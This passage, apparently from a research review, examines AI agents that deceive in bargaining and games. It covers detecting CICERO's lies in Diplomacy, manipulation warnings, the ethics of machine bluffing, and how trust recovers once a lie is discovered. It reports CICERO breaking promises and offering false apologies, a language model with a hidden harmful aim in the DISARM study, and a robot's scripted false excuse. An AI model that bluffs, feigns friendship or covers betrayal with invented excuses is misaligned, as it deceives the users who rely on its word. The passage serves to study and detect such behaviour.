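Suppose the recipient can expect 22% of the final score if it does what Austria asks and Austria keeps its word, 14% if it does what Austria asks and Austria betrays it, and 18% if it instead makes the moves CICERO would otherwise expect. The bait is the 4 points the recipient gains by helping if Austria keeps its word, and the switch is the 8 points it loses if Austria betrays it instead. If Austria expects 20% from betraying a recipient that helps and 15% from making the same moves without that help, its edge is the 5 points it gains from the help.

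A small neural network uses these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to flag lies. The researchers trained it on messages that human players had labelled as true or false, then tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, each message, the board and the orders CICERO predicted for the sender.

| Method | Recall (share of lies caught) | Precision (share of flags that were right) |
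|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual method | 0.238 | 0.950 |
| Llama, asked whether the message was deceptive | 0.551 | 0.095 |
| Llama, comparing messages with predicted orders | 0.065 | 0.147 |

When asked directly, Llama 3.1 flagged 45.5% of all messages. Only 8% of the messages were lies, so random flagging would have had a precision of 8%, and Llama's warnings were almost useless. The counterfactual method flagged only 20 messages, so its true precision could be as low as about 75%. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a current one might do much better.

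The method's three numbers measure the temptation to betray, which an honest player may resist. In the method's one false alarm, Germany made Russia a proposal and kept its word, though Germany could have profited from breaking it.

Of the 61 lies the software missed, 41 weren't proposals and contained no moves it could analyse. Correcting its translations by hand raised recall only to 0.300, so it would still miss feigned friendship and false excuses.

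The researchers also ran the method on Meta's collection of games, which includes human players and CICERO. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and people who compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders agreed with 72.7% of the flags. That figure counts every broken promise as deception and combines CICERO's messages with people's, so it doesn't measure the method's precision on lies told by a machine.

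A broken deal doesn't show that a player is a machine. In a conquest game in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people kept 65.4% of their deals and the comparison AI agents kept 70.2%. The method would also be hard to use outside board games, because it needs a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to both sides, and a liar in a negotiation hides what the outcomes are worth to them.

### Do warnings help?

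The DISARM experiment showed that labels pointing out manipulation can make people much less likely to go along with it. Li and colleagues compared less specific warnings. Participants noticed something unusual 8.6% of the time when they saw a single notice at the start, 20.0% when they saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted them if the agent's output was suspicious.

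Interrupting people seems to matter, since only 24% of those shown the opening notice remembered it. The share who correctly described what was wrong also rose, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert. This is better evidence than the rise in suspicion, because vague unease wouldn't usually lead to a correct description.

But every task involved a misleading agent, as in the DISARM experiment, so there is no false-alarm rate. The paper also describes three groups of about 100 people each, but reports the noticing rates for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The alert appeared at the right moment because the researchers knew when the agent was misleading people, whereas a real product would need a detector to trigger it.

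The alerts helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web-search task, noticing rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. In a travel-booking task that required more checking, it rose from 7.9% to 15%. An alert about a seller's false minimum might therefore do little, because the buyer has no way to check it.

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the deception often said they trusted the agents more afterwards. One said an alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

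### Does practice help?

There is much less evidence on whether practice helps. In the groups that saw reminders or alerts, over 90% of the participants who noticed a problem said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues take this as support for training people with simulated deception, but they didn't test whether anyone got better at spotting it.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, note that people's accuracy in judging human lies rises to about 70% when they use structured methods, such as special interviewing techniques or a rule about how detailed a statement is. These methods may not work on language models. The rule about detail relies on the idea, which Pfründer and colleagues describe, that accounts of real experiences contain details that invented ones lack. A language model selling a loaf of bread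 has no memory of baking it, so it can describe the flour in as much detail when it is lying as when it is telling the truth.

Researchers could test whether practice helps by letting players study finished games with the lies marked, then measuring their hit rate and false-alarm rate in new games. Some of the new games should use a different model, to check whether the players have learned only one agent's habits.

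### Lie-detection software

The largest experiments on software that advises people about whether a statement is a lie used only lies written by humans. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a program on true and false statements about people's weekend plans. They asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each. Everyone knew that half the statements were lies. Some judges had no help, some always saw the program's prediction, and some could buy it for £0.05.

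Each row of the table covers 255 lies and 255 honest statements. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Lies caught | Honest statements called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict always shown | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Verdict optional | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Program alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

People who always saw a lie detector's verdict caught more than twice as many lies as people without help, with almost no rise in false accusations. Making the verdict optional also doubled the number of lies caught, but false accusations rose by about a third. Only 31% of the judges given this option bought the verdict. When the verdict was "lie", they made an accusation 85% of the time, compared with 40% for judges who saw it without asking. People who choose to consult a lie detector may trust it too much.

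The program alone was the most accurate, but it labeled nearly half of the honest statements as lies, so it would be almost useless in a game where lies are rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages were lies, about the rate in Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy games, it would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 450 honest messages. The counterfactual method misses far more lies, but a player could take its warnings seriously.

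People may not get the full benefit of even a very accurate lie-detection program. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people a made-up program's verdicts on statements about events such as car accidents and operations. The program was either 89% or 54% accurate. They measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would be rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. The more accurate program scored 0.90 on its own, but people who saw its verdicts and made the final judgement scored 0.76. People were especially likely to reject its verdict when it labelled a statement a lie with high confidence.

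This was partly because people overestimated their own ability to spot lies. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people dislike accusing someone of lying, since a false accusation has social consequences for the accuser. Those consequences are probably milder when the accused is a program, so players might accept a detector's warnings, including its false alarms, more readily when they are about an agent than when they are about a person.

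## Do people accept bluffing by a machine, and do they lie back?

People who haggle expect some bluffing from each other. They may not accept it from a program, and may feel freer to lie to one. Research on these questions mostly measures what people approve of and how often they lie themselves, so it provides little evidence about how often agents deceive or how often people notice.

### Bluffing as part of the game

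The best-known defence of bluffing is Albert Carr's 1968 essay "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", which compares business to poker. In a passage quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr writes that most business bluffing is simply "game strategy" and, as in poker, "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer". A poker player can bluff a friend out of a good hand without doing wrong, because both sat down knowing this could happen.

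American legal ethics contains a similar idea. The model rules for lawyers forbid knowingly false statements of material fact. But *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics* explains that, under an official comment, statements about price or value don't ordinarily count as material fact because of the accepted conventions of negotiation. A lawyer can therefore probably say that a client's claim is worth at least 70 when the client would settle for 40. Inventing a rival offer of 60 is riskier, because whether an offer exists is a matter of fact. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* cites the law professor Art Hinshaw's uncomfortable conclusion that lying can be "ethical" under this rule, and argues that lawyers can't tell where acceptable bluffing ends.

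Carr's argument about people extends easily to machines. If the conventions of bargaining make a bluff acceptable, it shouldn't matter who makes it. In the earlier price example, the buyer pays 80 whether a person or a program claimed the false minimum of 70. A seller whose agent had to reveal its real limit would be at a disadvantage against a buyer who could bluff. Some AI researchers seem to take a similar view. Pan and colleagues left one kind of bluff, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed one, out of their categories of misaligned behaviour because it can be a legitimate tactic.

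The poker comparison works only if the players have accepted the rules. *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, a set of course notes on the essay, includes the objection that not everyone has accepted them or can leave the game. A tenant whose landlord negotiates the rent through an agent may not realise that its "final offer" is a bluff, and can't simply leave the negotiation. The worry about putting honest sellers at a disadvantage is also weakened by the fact that an honest agent can decline to state its limit.

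### Why a machine might be different

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, written partly in response to the agent that Lewis and colleagues trained, suggests that the poker comparison fails when the situation invites the listener's trust. Professional negotiators don't usually invite each other to trust what they say about their limits, but a chatbot that introduces itself as a helpful assistant arguably does, even if its next message is about price. People may also expect different things from human and AI negotiators, and those expectations may vary between cultures, so an agent trained on one country's negotiations could bluff where people don't expect it.

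In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues propose standards of truthfulness for AI that are more precise than those for people and become stricter over time. Social norms and laws limit lying by people, but they work less well on programs. A human negotiator caught lying may feel ashamed, lose a client or face a lawsuit, while a program has no social reputation to protect and isn't deterred by a customer's anger.

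A machine may also have an unfair advantage. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to make it much harder for people to lie about their BATNAs (their best alternatives to a deal), because it can check public information almost instantly and might even detect lies from facial movements. Eidenmüller thinks this will leave less room for manipulation, which is plausible if both sides have such an agent. If only one does, its owner can detect the other side's bluffs while hiding their own. The prediction about faces is speculative, but software can already compare a supposed rival offer with published prices.

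Smolinski and colleagues, in a 2026 article on ethical guidelines for negotiation agents, raise the possibility that agents could influence people unconsciously. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) replies that the psychological evidence they cite is weak. The case against machine bluffing doesn't depend on unconscious influence, since an ordinary lie about price can work when the buyer can't check it.

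Defenders of bluffing can answer some of these points. A company can tell customers that its agent represents the company and may bluff, and people can shame or sue the company even though they can't shame the program. Human bluffers also rarely suffer for lying about their limits, because the other side seldom learns the real limits. These answers are good for dealings between two businesses but weaker for ordinary customers, who may forget a notice, as most people did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

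Whether the listener knows that bluffing is allowed therefore seems to matter more than whether the bluffer is a machine. CICERO's opponents knew that Diplomacy players could lie about their orders, but someone who asks a shop's chatbot for its best price may assume the answer is true.

### What people would let their own agent do

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020), Mell, Lucas and colleagues describe a questionnaire they developed about such tactics, the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory. People rate 17 tactics that an agent could use on their behalf, from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The tactics fall into five groups.

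| Type of tactic | Example | Average rating in each of three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining | Opening with an extreme demand | 5.2, 5.2, 5.0 |
| Withholding information | Hiding the real bottom line | 5.1, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Positive emotion | Seeming to care about the opponent's welfare | 4.9, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerating one's alternatives to a deal | 3.7, 3.5, 3.8 |
| Negative emotion | Expressing anger to win concessions | 3.4, 3.2, 3.7 |

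People were much more willing to accept an agent keeping quiet than lying. On average they were slightly against misrepresentation, which included exaggerating a BATNA, denying accurate information and misstating goals and interests, as in the fixed-pie lie. No item specifically covers claiming a false lowest price, which may be the bluff people are most willing to accept.

The ratings also cover only what people would let an agent do to somebody else. A person might authorise a bluff and still resent being bluffed. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same tactics when an opponent uses them, and telling half of them that the opponent is an AI.

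Some evidence exists on how people judge lies told by robots, but it does not cover bargaining. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a 2024 study by Rosero and colleagues, in which nearly 500 people read about robots deceiving people in medical, cleaning and retail settings. They disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people, and took a more favourable view of a lie that spared a patient emotional pain. A seller's bluff resembles neither, since it involves no secret filming and is not meant to spare the listener pain. Rosero, quoted in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), says that experiments with real or simulated robots would probably reveal more about how people see such deception than written scenarios do.

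### Does having an agent make people approve of more deception?

In the first of the three studies, 741 American adults imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house. Some imagined doing it themselves and others programming an agent to do it. The researchers averaged the ratings for misrepresentation, withholding information and negative emotion into a deception score. It was 4.17 for people with an agent and 3.86 for people negotiating for themselves.

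The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). A randomly chosen person from the agent group would have a higher score than one from the other group about 57% of the time. A second study, of 173 people, found a similar gap (4.00 against 3.74), though on its own that result could have been due to chance. Because the score combines lying with silence and displays of anger, it isn't clear how much more lying people would authorise.

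Among people negotiating for themselves, those with more experience approved of more deception, but experience made no clear difference among those with an agent. Having an agent seems to have mainly affected novices, raising their approval of deception close to that of experienced negotiators.

The second study only partly supported the researchers' suspicion that unpleasant negotiations had made experienced negotiators cynical. Experienced negotiators reported more pleasant negotiations than novices did. But among people with similar amounts of experience, those whose negotiations had been less pleasant approved of more deception.

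Earlier work by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that delegation had the opposite effect, and people treated others more fairly when they acted through an agent. Their participants had to specify how the agent would respond to every possible offer, whereas the inventory asks people whether they approve of tactics described in general terms. Authorising "exaggeration" may be easier than writing down the exact unfair deal you want.

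*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 study, supports this explanation. Participants reported die rolls and could cheat by misreporting them. More of them cheated when they could be less explicit about it. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules and about 50% when they instructed it through training data. Only a small minority were honest when they just set the machine a goal.

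Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, says in the Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?* that people find cheating psychologically easier when they can get a machine to do it. But some of this ease may come from delegating to anyone. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, participants in a related tax experiment wanted only slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. Misreporting a die roll or one's taxes also differs from bluffing an opponent who may be bluffing too.

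### After a tough negotiation

*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) tested whether a single negotiation could change how much deception people approve of. Participants filled in the inventory as instructions for their own agent. They then spent ten minutes on IAGO dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another participant, and filled in the inventory again.

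Each person faced one of four agents. Two were tough, demanding nearly everything at first and conceding slowly, and two made fair offers throughout. One agent of each kind was polite and the other was rude. When someone complained, "Your offer sucks!", a rude agent replied, "Well, so does your face!" None of the four lied, and all answered questions about their preferences honestly.

The tough agents scored 36.6 points on average, compared with 32.1 for the fair agents. People scored 24.7 against tough agents and 30.1 against fair ones. The table shows how people's ratings changed.

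| Tactics and opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation, tough opponent | 3.63 | 4.09 |
| Misrepresentation, fair opponent | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| All deceptive tactics, tough opponent | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| All deceptive tactics, fair opponent | 4.30 | 3.99 |

The changes after tough and fair opponents differed significantly, both for misrepresentation (*p* = 0.03) and for all deceptive tactics (*p* = 0.02). Rudeness had no clear effect. The difference between tough and fair opponents held after the researchers adjusted for how many points people had earned, so it wasn't just revenge for a low score. The researchers suggest that people responded to tough bargaining with tough tactics of their own, without distinguishing between a tough demand and a lie.

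It is less certain that the tough agents made people more willing to deceive. The rise in the overall deception score after a tough opponent could have been chance (*p* = 0.16), while the fall after a fair opponent was clearer (*p* = 0.03). People who went on to face a tough agent also happened to start with lower ratings for misrepresentation than those who faced a fair one, and unusually low scores tend to rise when people answer again. After the negotiation, the two groups' ratings for misrepresentation differed by 0.25 points, which could also have been chance.

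This experiment is the third study in the 2020 paper, so it isn't a separate confirmation. Still, it suggests that an agent can affect how much deception people approve of without deceiving them. If people act on what they say they would authorise, a company that programs its agent to be honest but ruthless might hear more lies from its customers.

### Do people lie more when the opponent is a machine?

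IAGO can record actual deception, rather than approval of it, because players choose messages from a menu and the software can detect when they state false preferences or a false BATNA. Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, compared these records with people's own accounts. People who had lied rated themselves as less truthful, which gives some support to studies, such as the Diplomacy games, that rely on players to admit their lies. However, a technical fault left records for only 64 of the 258 participants, and the published statistics imply that the smaller group, presumably the liars, had at most 15 people.

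In the same study, people who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes imagination and curiosity, were more likely to say that they had been truthful. They were also more likely to say that deception was necessary to succeed, so beliefs about lying can be only loosely connected to reports of doing it.

Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, tested whether people lie more to an opponent they think is an AI. All 82 valid participants bargained with a scripted opponent, which the researchers described to some as a person and to others as an AI. The description made no significant difference to how much people lied (*p* = 0.60), although they felt more emotionally engaged with the supposed human.

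The published percentages imply that 20 of the 82 people lied. The two groups' lying rates differed by only about five percentage points, and the paper doesn't report which group lied more. With so few people, the true gap could be more than 20 points, so the experiment can't show that people treat humans and machines alike.

Participants' choice about sharing their webcam had a clearer connection with lying. They believed that sharing it would let the opponent see their facial expressions. Of those who refused, 39.3% lied, compared with 16.7% of those who agreed. Jahan and Mell suggest that hiding one's face makes lying easier, but participants who already planned to lie may have chosen to stay hidden. After adjusting for the webcam choice, liars scored about four points more than honest participants, so lying may have helped them.

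In the 2024 Diplomacy games, by contrast, players lied more often to CICERO than to each other. The results may differ because CICERO also played differently from people, and players might have lied just as much to a person who played that way. Jahan and Mell avoided this problem by using a scripted opponent under both descriptions.

The threat of revenge may matter even more. Diplomacy players who lie to another person may face retaliation for the next two hours. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that players expected none from CICERO, which would have given them a good reason to lie to it rather than to people. This reason doesn't apply to a single negotiation on IAGO, where neither a human nor an AI gets a chance to retaliate.

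Research on customer service also suggests that people are less honest with machines. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) reports a pilot study and three experiments in which people expressed more willingness to behave unethically towards an AI agent than towards a human employee. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less judged by the AI. The effect was strongest when people were unlikely to get caught and being moral was less important to their identity. Prompting people to think about being judged did not make them feel more judged by the AI.

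These experiments measured intentions rather than lies, and cheating a shop is plainly wrong, while bluffing in a negotiation may not be. Someone who sees bluffing as part of the game has little reason to fear being judged for it, so replacing a human opponent with a machine might change their behaviour less. But people may still bargain differently in other ways. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), which labelled bargainers as human or AI, participants rated how much the labels changed their strategy at 3.81 out of 6 on average. They could have made tougher demands without lying more.

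Researchers could test whether the threat of revenge explains the Diplomacy result by having people play several rounds against the same scripted opponent, again described as either a person or an AI. The opponent would punish lies in later rounds of some games and ignore them in others. If people lie more to machines because they don't expect revenge, the difference in lying should shrink once the supposed AI starts to retaliate, but it should mostly remain if they lie more because they feel less judged.

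## What happens to trust and cooperation once the deception is discovered?

Someone who catches an agent bluffing can stop dealing with it, retaliate, or continue because the deals are still good. To find out which people choose, researchers would need them to play several rounds with an agent, learn that it has lied, and then keep playing. No experiment found so far does this with a language model's bluff. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people lying to each other, studies of robots that broke promises or let their partners down, and one study in which people learned that a language model had manipulated them.

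Some recent research replaces the human player with a second model. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), simulated customers who started out more trusting caught fewer lies and lost more trust by the end. The paper warns against treating its figures as estimates of human trust. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies broken promises in repeated games between models, and *From Apology to Action* (2026) studies whether models cooperate after apologising, but neither shows how a person would react.

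### A trust game in dollars

Researchers usually test this with the trust game. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) ran a version with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. Each round, the player starts with $6 and can keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing triples the money to $18, and the partner then decides how much to give back. If the partner returns half, both end the round with $9, but if the partner returns nothing, the player loses the $6 and the partner keeps all $18.

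Suppose the player expects the partner to return $9 with probability *q* and nothing otherwise. Passing the money is worth 9*q* dollars on average and keeping it is worth $6, so a player who cares only about money should pass when *q* is above two-thirds. If discovering a lie lowers *q* from 95% to 70%, the player trusts the partner much less but still passes the money. A further, smaller drop to 60% ends the cooperation.

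Researchers measure both the trust people report, usually on a questionnaire, and the money they entrust. In one experiment, the two measures agreed closely. Only 24 of the 262 people ever reported more trust in a round when they kept the money than in one when they passed it.

### What a lie does between people

Schweitzer and his co-authors scripted the partner's behaviour, but the players thought their partner was another participant. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a message promising to return $12. The others received no message, so their partner returned just as little but hadn't lied.

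Before round 3, some players received a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on. Others received an apology, both messages, or neither. The table shows the estimated effects, in percentage points, on the share of players who passed the money. The lies column compares only players who received neither message.

| Round | Effect of the earlier lies | Effect of a promise, no earlier lies | Effect of a promise after lies |
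|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +58 | +7 |
| 4 | −15 | +35 | +12 |
| 5 | −30 | +15 | +11 |
| 6 | −36 | +7 | +10 |

In round 3, players whose partner had lied to them were no less likely to pass the money than players whose partner had been greedy but had not lied. Once the partner began to behave well, players who had not been lied to gradually started trusting again, while many of those who had been lied to held back.

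When a partner had been greedy but hadn't lied, a promise restored trust in one round. Good behaviour without a promise also restored it, but took several rounds. After a partner had made two false promises, a third did little.

The apology had no clear effect, with or without earlier lies. It covered taking too much but not the false promises, and it included no offer to return money, so a better apology might have worked. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) found that the effect of an apology in another trust game depended on whether it came with a promise.

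Schweitzer and his co-authors conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. They estimate a permanent 37-point gap by extending a curve fitted to a few rounds, so it is safer to say that trust had not recovered by round 6. The lies also led more people to pass their money in the early rounds, by about 35 points in round 2. More of the deceived players therefore lost $6, and some of their later caution may have been a reaction to the loss rather than to the lies.

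In another respect, the experiment made trust too easy to recover. Players who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned, so everyone saw the partner reform. A customer who stops dealing with a company's agent after catching it in a lie would not find out that the company had fixed the agent.

### Did the lies pay?

The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the partner's earnings. According to its table, lying earned the partner $4.62 more per round than being greedy in silence over the first two rounds, then $1.89 less per round over the next four, for a net gain of about $1.70. According to the text, the early gain was $3.57 per round and the later loss was $2.53 per round, for a net loss of about $3. The table fits the round-by-round estimates better.

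An agent that lies does worse the longer the game goes on. If its lies are discovered, an agent that negotiates with the same supplier every month could lose a lot, while one that sells somebody a used car once has little to lose.

These lies were also promises that the partner broke within minutes. They resemble CICERO's broken agreements more than a seller's false minimum price, which the buyer may never discover and may consider fair. So the experiment probably overstates how much a bargaining bluff would reduce trust.

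### Do people react more strongly when a machine lets them down?

Robot studies provide most of the direct comparisons. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022), Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues had 44 people lend real money to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who collected boxes in a virtual maze. Before each of five rounds, the partner promised a return, and the lender chose how much to risk, from $1 to $13.

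In rounds 3 and 4, the partner let the lender down in one of three ways. It ran the maze badly, it collected boxes whose earnings it didn't have to share, or it performed well but sent back less than it had promised. The lender got back the same amount in every case, so the researchers could separate the effect of a broken promise from the effect of losing money.

In a study of 44 people, lenders who received less than their partner had promised did not cut their loans more than lenders whose partner had simply played badly. Whether the partner was a robot did not matter either. But the study had six conditions, with only about seven people in each, so it could easily have missed a large difference.

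Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, also found no difference between human and robot partners. People followed a virtual partner through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had knowingly taken the faster, riskier route. People's ratings of the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity all recovered after the first explanation, but only the ability rating recovered after the second. The partner hadn't lied in either case, but a bluff is also a choice, so an agent caught bluffing might have more trouble regaining trust than one that gets a fact wrong.

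Other research did find differences between robots and people. In a 2021 Air Force Research Laboratory report, robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than people after letting a partner down, but only in some conditions, and poor performance had much stronger effects than selfishness or broken promises. Kox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged robots more harshly than humans for incompetence, but less harshly for selfish or unprincipled behaviour. If that holds for language models, a customer might forgive an agent's bluff more readily than an arithmetic mistake.

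People may also be slower to stop trusting an AI than a person. In *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who is more trustworthy, AI or people?"), participants played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners labelled as human or AI. Each partner returned money 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, whatever its label. People invested about equally in both at first, but later invested more often in the AI partners and were less likely to stop investing after losing money to one. Perhaps a loss to a program feels more like bad luck than betrayal. The partners made no promises, so the result doesn't show how people respond to a lie. But if people are also more patient with AI after a lie, a dishonest agent could exploit them for longer than a dishonest person could.

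### Revenge on a robot

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) studied retaliation directly in *I Don't Believe You*. They had 82 people play a shooting game on tablets against a humanoid robot called Echo. Before round 3, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it.

For half the players, Echo immediately said that it had hit the wrong button. For the others, it shouted, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button. In round 4, each player received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return.

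| What Echo said | Players who froze Echo in round 4 |
|---|---|
| Claimed a mistake, then apologised | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Claimed a mistake, then denied it | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Cheered, then apologised | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Cheered, then denied it | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Freezing Echo was usually a poor choice. It earned players about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the alternative, which blew up every asteroid on the screen. Many of the players who froze Echo later gave revenge as a reason. One wrote that they wanted "to get Echo back for lying to me".

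The anger didn't last. Players had two more chances to freeze Echo, in rounds 6 and 9. The published averages imply that about 19% of those who had heard it cheer froze it then, compared with 21% of those who had heard it claim a mistake. Fifty of the 82 players never froze Echo, and 11 froze it every time. Of the 20 who felt they had made Echo a promise in return, 18 never froze it, even though it had broken its own promise first.

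The study had no group in which Echo kept its promise, so some players might have frozen it anyway as a tactic. It also had no human opponent and took place before modern chatbots, and players lost only a few seconds of a game when Echo broke its promise. Still, the study suggests that most people keep cooperating after a small betrayal when they would lose something by taking revenge.

Players' trust ratings also didn't match their behaviour here. Those who heard Echo cheer and then deny everything took revenge most often, but their trust ratings at the end of the game weren't significantly lower than anyone else's. By then they had played several more rounds, including one in which Echo passed up a chance to freeze them. A questionnaire given only at the end would have missed the strongest reaction in the experiment.

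### Excuses and apologies

Echo's "mistake" was a lie, since the researchers had programmed it to break the promise. The false excuse protected it from revenge, much as CICERO's late apologies seem to have kept its allies cooperating. A language model can easily produce such excuses, but they are risky if someone can check the logs. Sebo and colleagues cite research on people in which a denial, once discovered to be false, left the person less trusted than an apology would have.

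Trust also becomes harder to repair when the violations are repeated. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments in which a robot let people down three times and responded with apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After the third time, none of these fully restored people's view of its ability or integrity, and denials were the least effective.

Research on how chatbots can recover trust mostly concerns errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) asked people to compare apologies from language-model chatbots for three kinds of error. People generally preferred an apology that explained what had gone wrong. The error closest to a lie was when the chatbot had made something up. People considered this serious but had no clear favourite among the apologies for it. The study did not measure whether people relied on the chatbot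 again.

Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, measured later decisions over seven rounds of a simulated investment task. People trusted a chatbot that behaved like a friend more than one that behaved like a servant, and the friendly one kept more of their trust after the system made it fail. Friendliness might also protect an agent that had lied, or it might make the lie feel worse. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because its chatbots failed without deceiving anyone.

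### After the manipulation comes out

The DISARM experiment comes closest to showing how people react when they discover a current model's lie. Smith and colleagues had people take advice from a language model with a harmful hidden aim. People who saw warnings during the conversation rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for people who saw none (*d* = −0.84, a large difference). Their ratings of its competence and their intention to act on its advice were also lower, but by less (*d* = −0.52 for both).

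Even after the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim at the end, people who had seen the warnings earlier rated the advice lower than people who had just found out. Perhaps the latter had already accepted some of the advice and were reluctant to abandon it. A negotiator who learns of a bluff only after signing might likewise find reasons to defend the deal.

The transcripts give some idea of how people treat a model they know to be manipulative. Fewer than 5% of the messages from people who saw warnings confronted the model about its motives, and under 1% were hostile. People were far more likely to argue with its claims or ask for something more specific. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, but many of these were probably sent before the warnings began, since each person sent about eight messages and the warnings appeared only after the third.

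Participants also had to send at least seven messages, so the study can't show how many would have left. They didn't interact with the model again after the full disclosure.

In their week-long texting experiment, Gressel and colleagues measured trust only before revealing that one of the partners was a machine, so the results don't show how much of that trust remained afterward.

### Does distrust spread?

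Texas McCombs' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies, ten of which were online games involving cash. People who had dealt with one untrustworthy partner were less willing to trust a different person in a similar situation.

Smith and colleagues found signs of the same effect with AI. Before and after the experiment, participants rated AI assistants in general on the competence of their advice, their concern for users' best interests and their honesty about their aims. Participants also rated their own willingness to act on an assistant's advice without checking it. All four ratings fell, whether or not participants had seen warnings. The rating for concern for users' best interests fell further among those who had seen them (*d* = −0.32).

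This is the best evidence that one deceptive model can damage the reputation of others, but it has weaknesses. Every participant met a manipulative model, so the drop could have come partly from reading the researchers' explanation of how AI can manipulate people. Participants gave the second set of ratings within minutes of that explanation, and the effect might have disappeared by the next day. Nobody offered them a different AI adviser to see whether they would trust it.

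There is even less evidence about trust in developers. Kox and colleagues argue that when a machine's choices reflect its design, people may also distrust the companies that built and deployed it. That seems likely for bargaining agents, because a customer who catches one lying can reasonably wonder who told it to lie. But the studies described here measured trust in the partner or in AI generally, so they don't show whether the customer would blame the shop, the company that made the model, or neither.

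### The cost of suspecting an honest agent

Distrust can also be a mistake. Suppose a partner in the trust game would have returned $9, but the player suspects a trick and keeps the $6. The player misses a gain of $3, and the partner misses $9. The player may sensibly refuse, since trusting a cheat would lose the whole $6, but an honest partner bears three-quarters of the combined cost of that caution.

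*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* measured a loss of this kind among 2,234 people. They played in groups of three, and in each of ten rounds at least two members had to agree on how to split 12 points. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Players could not see their own label.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (£0.73 against £0.88), mainly because they got worse terms. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their opening proposals. Players labelled as AI were also left out of slightly more agreements.

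People may have imposed this penalty for reasons other than suspicion of lying. They might have thought that a program would accept less, or that it mattered less if a program got nothing. But describing the AI as a delegate for a human barely reduced the gap, from £0.16 to £0.15 per round. Someone who sends an honest agent to bargain could therefore lose money because of other people's attitudes to AI, whatever the reasons for them.

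PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a similar loss in two-sided games. When people knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, they showed less trust and earned less as a result. In nearly all the games, the AI's own choices did not cause this. When people weren't sure whether they faced a person or a machine, they behaved as they would with a person. A company could avoid this loss of trust by hiding that its agent is a machine, but it would then deceive its customers about something they evidently care about.

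People don't always start out suspicious of a language model. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation was high, and at first it was about as common as in an earlier experiment between people. The researchers varied how often people could chat with the model, but not whether it kept its word.

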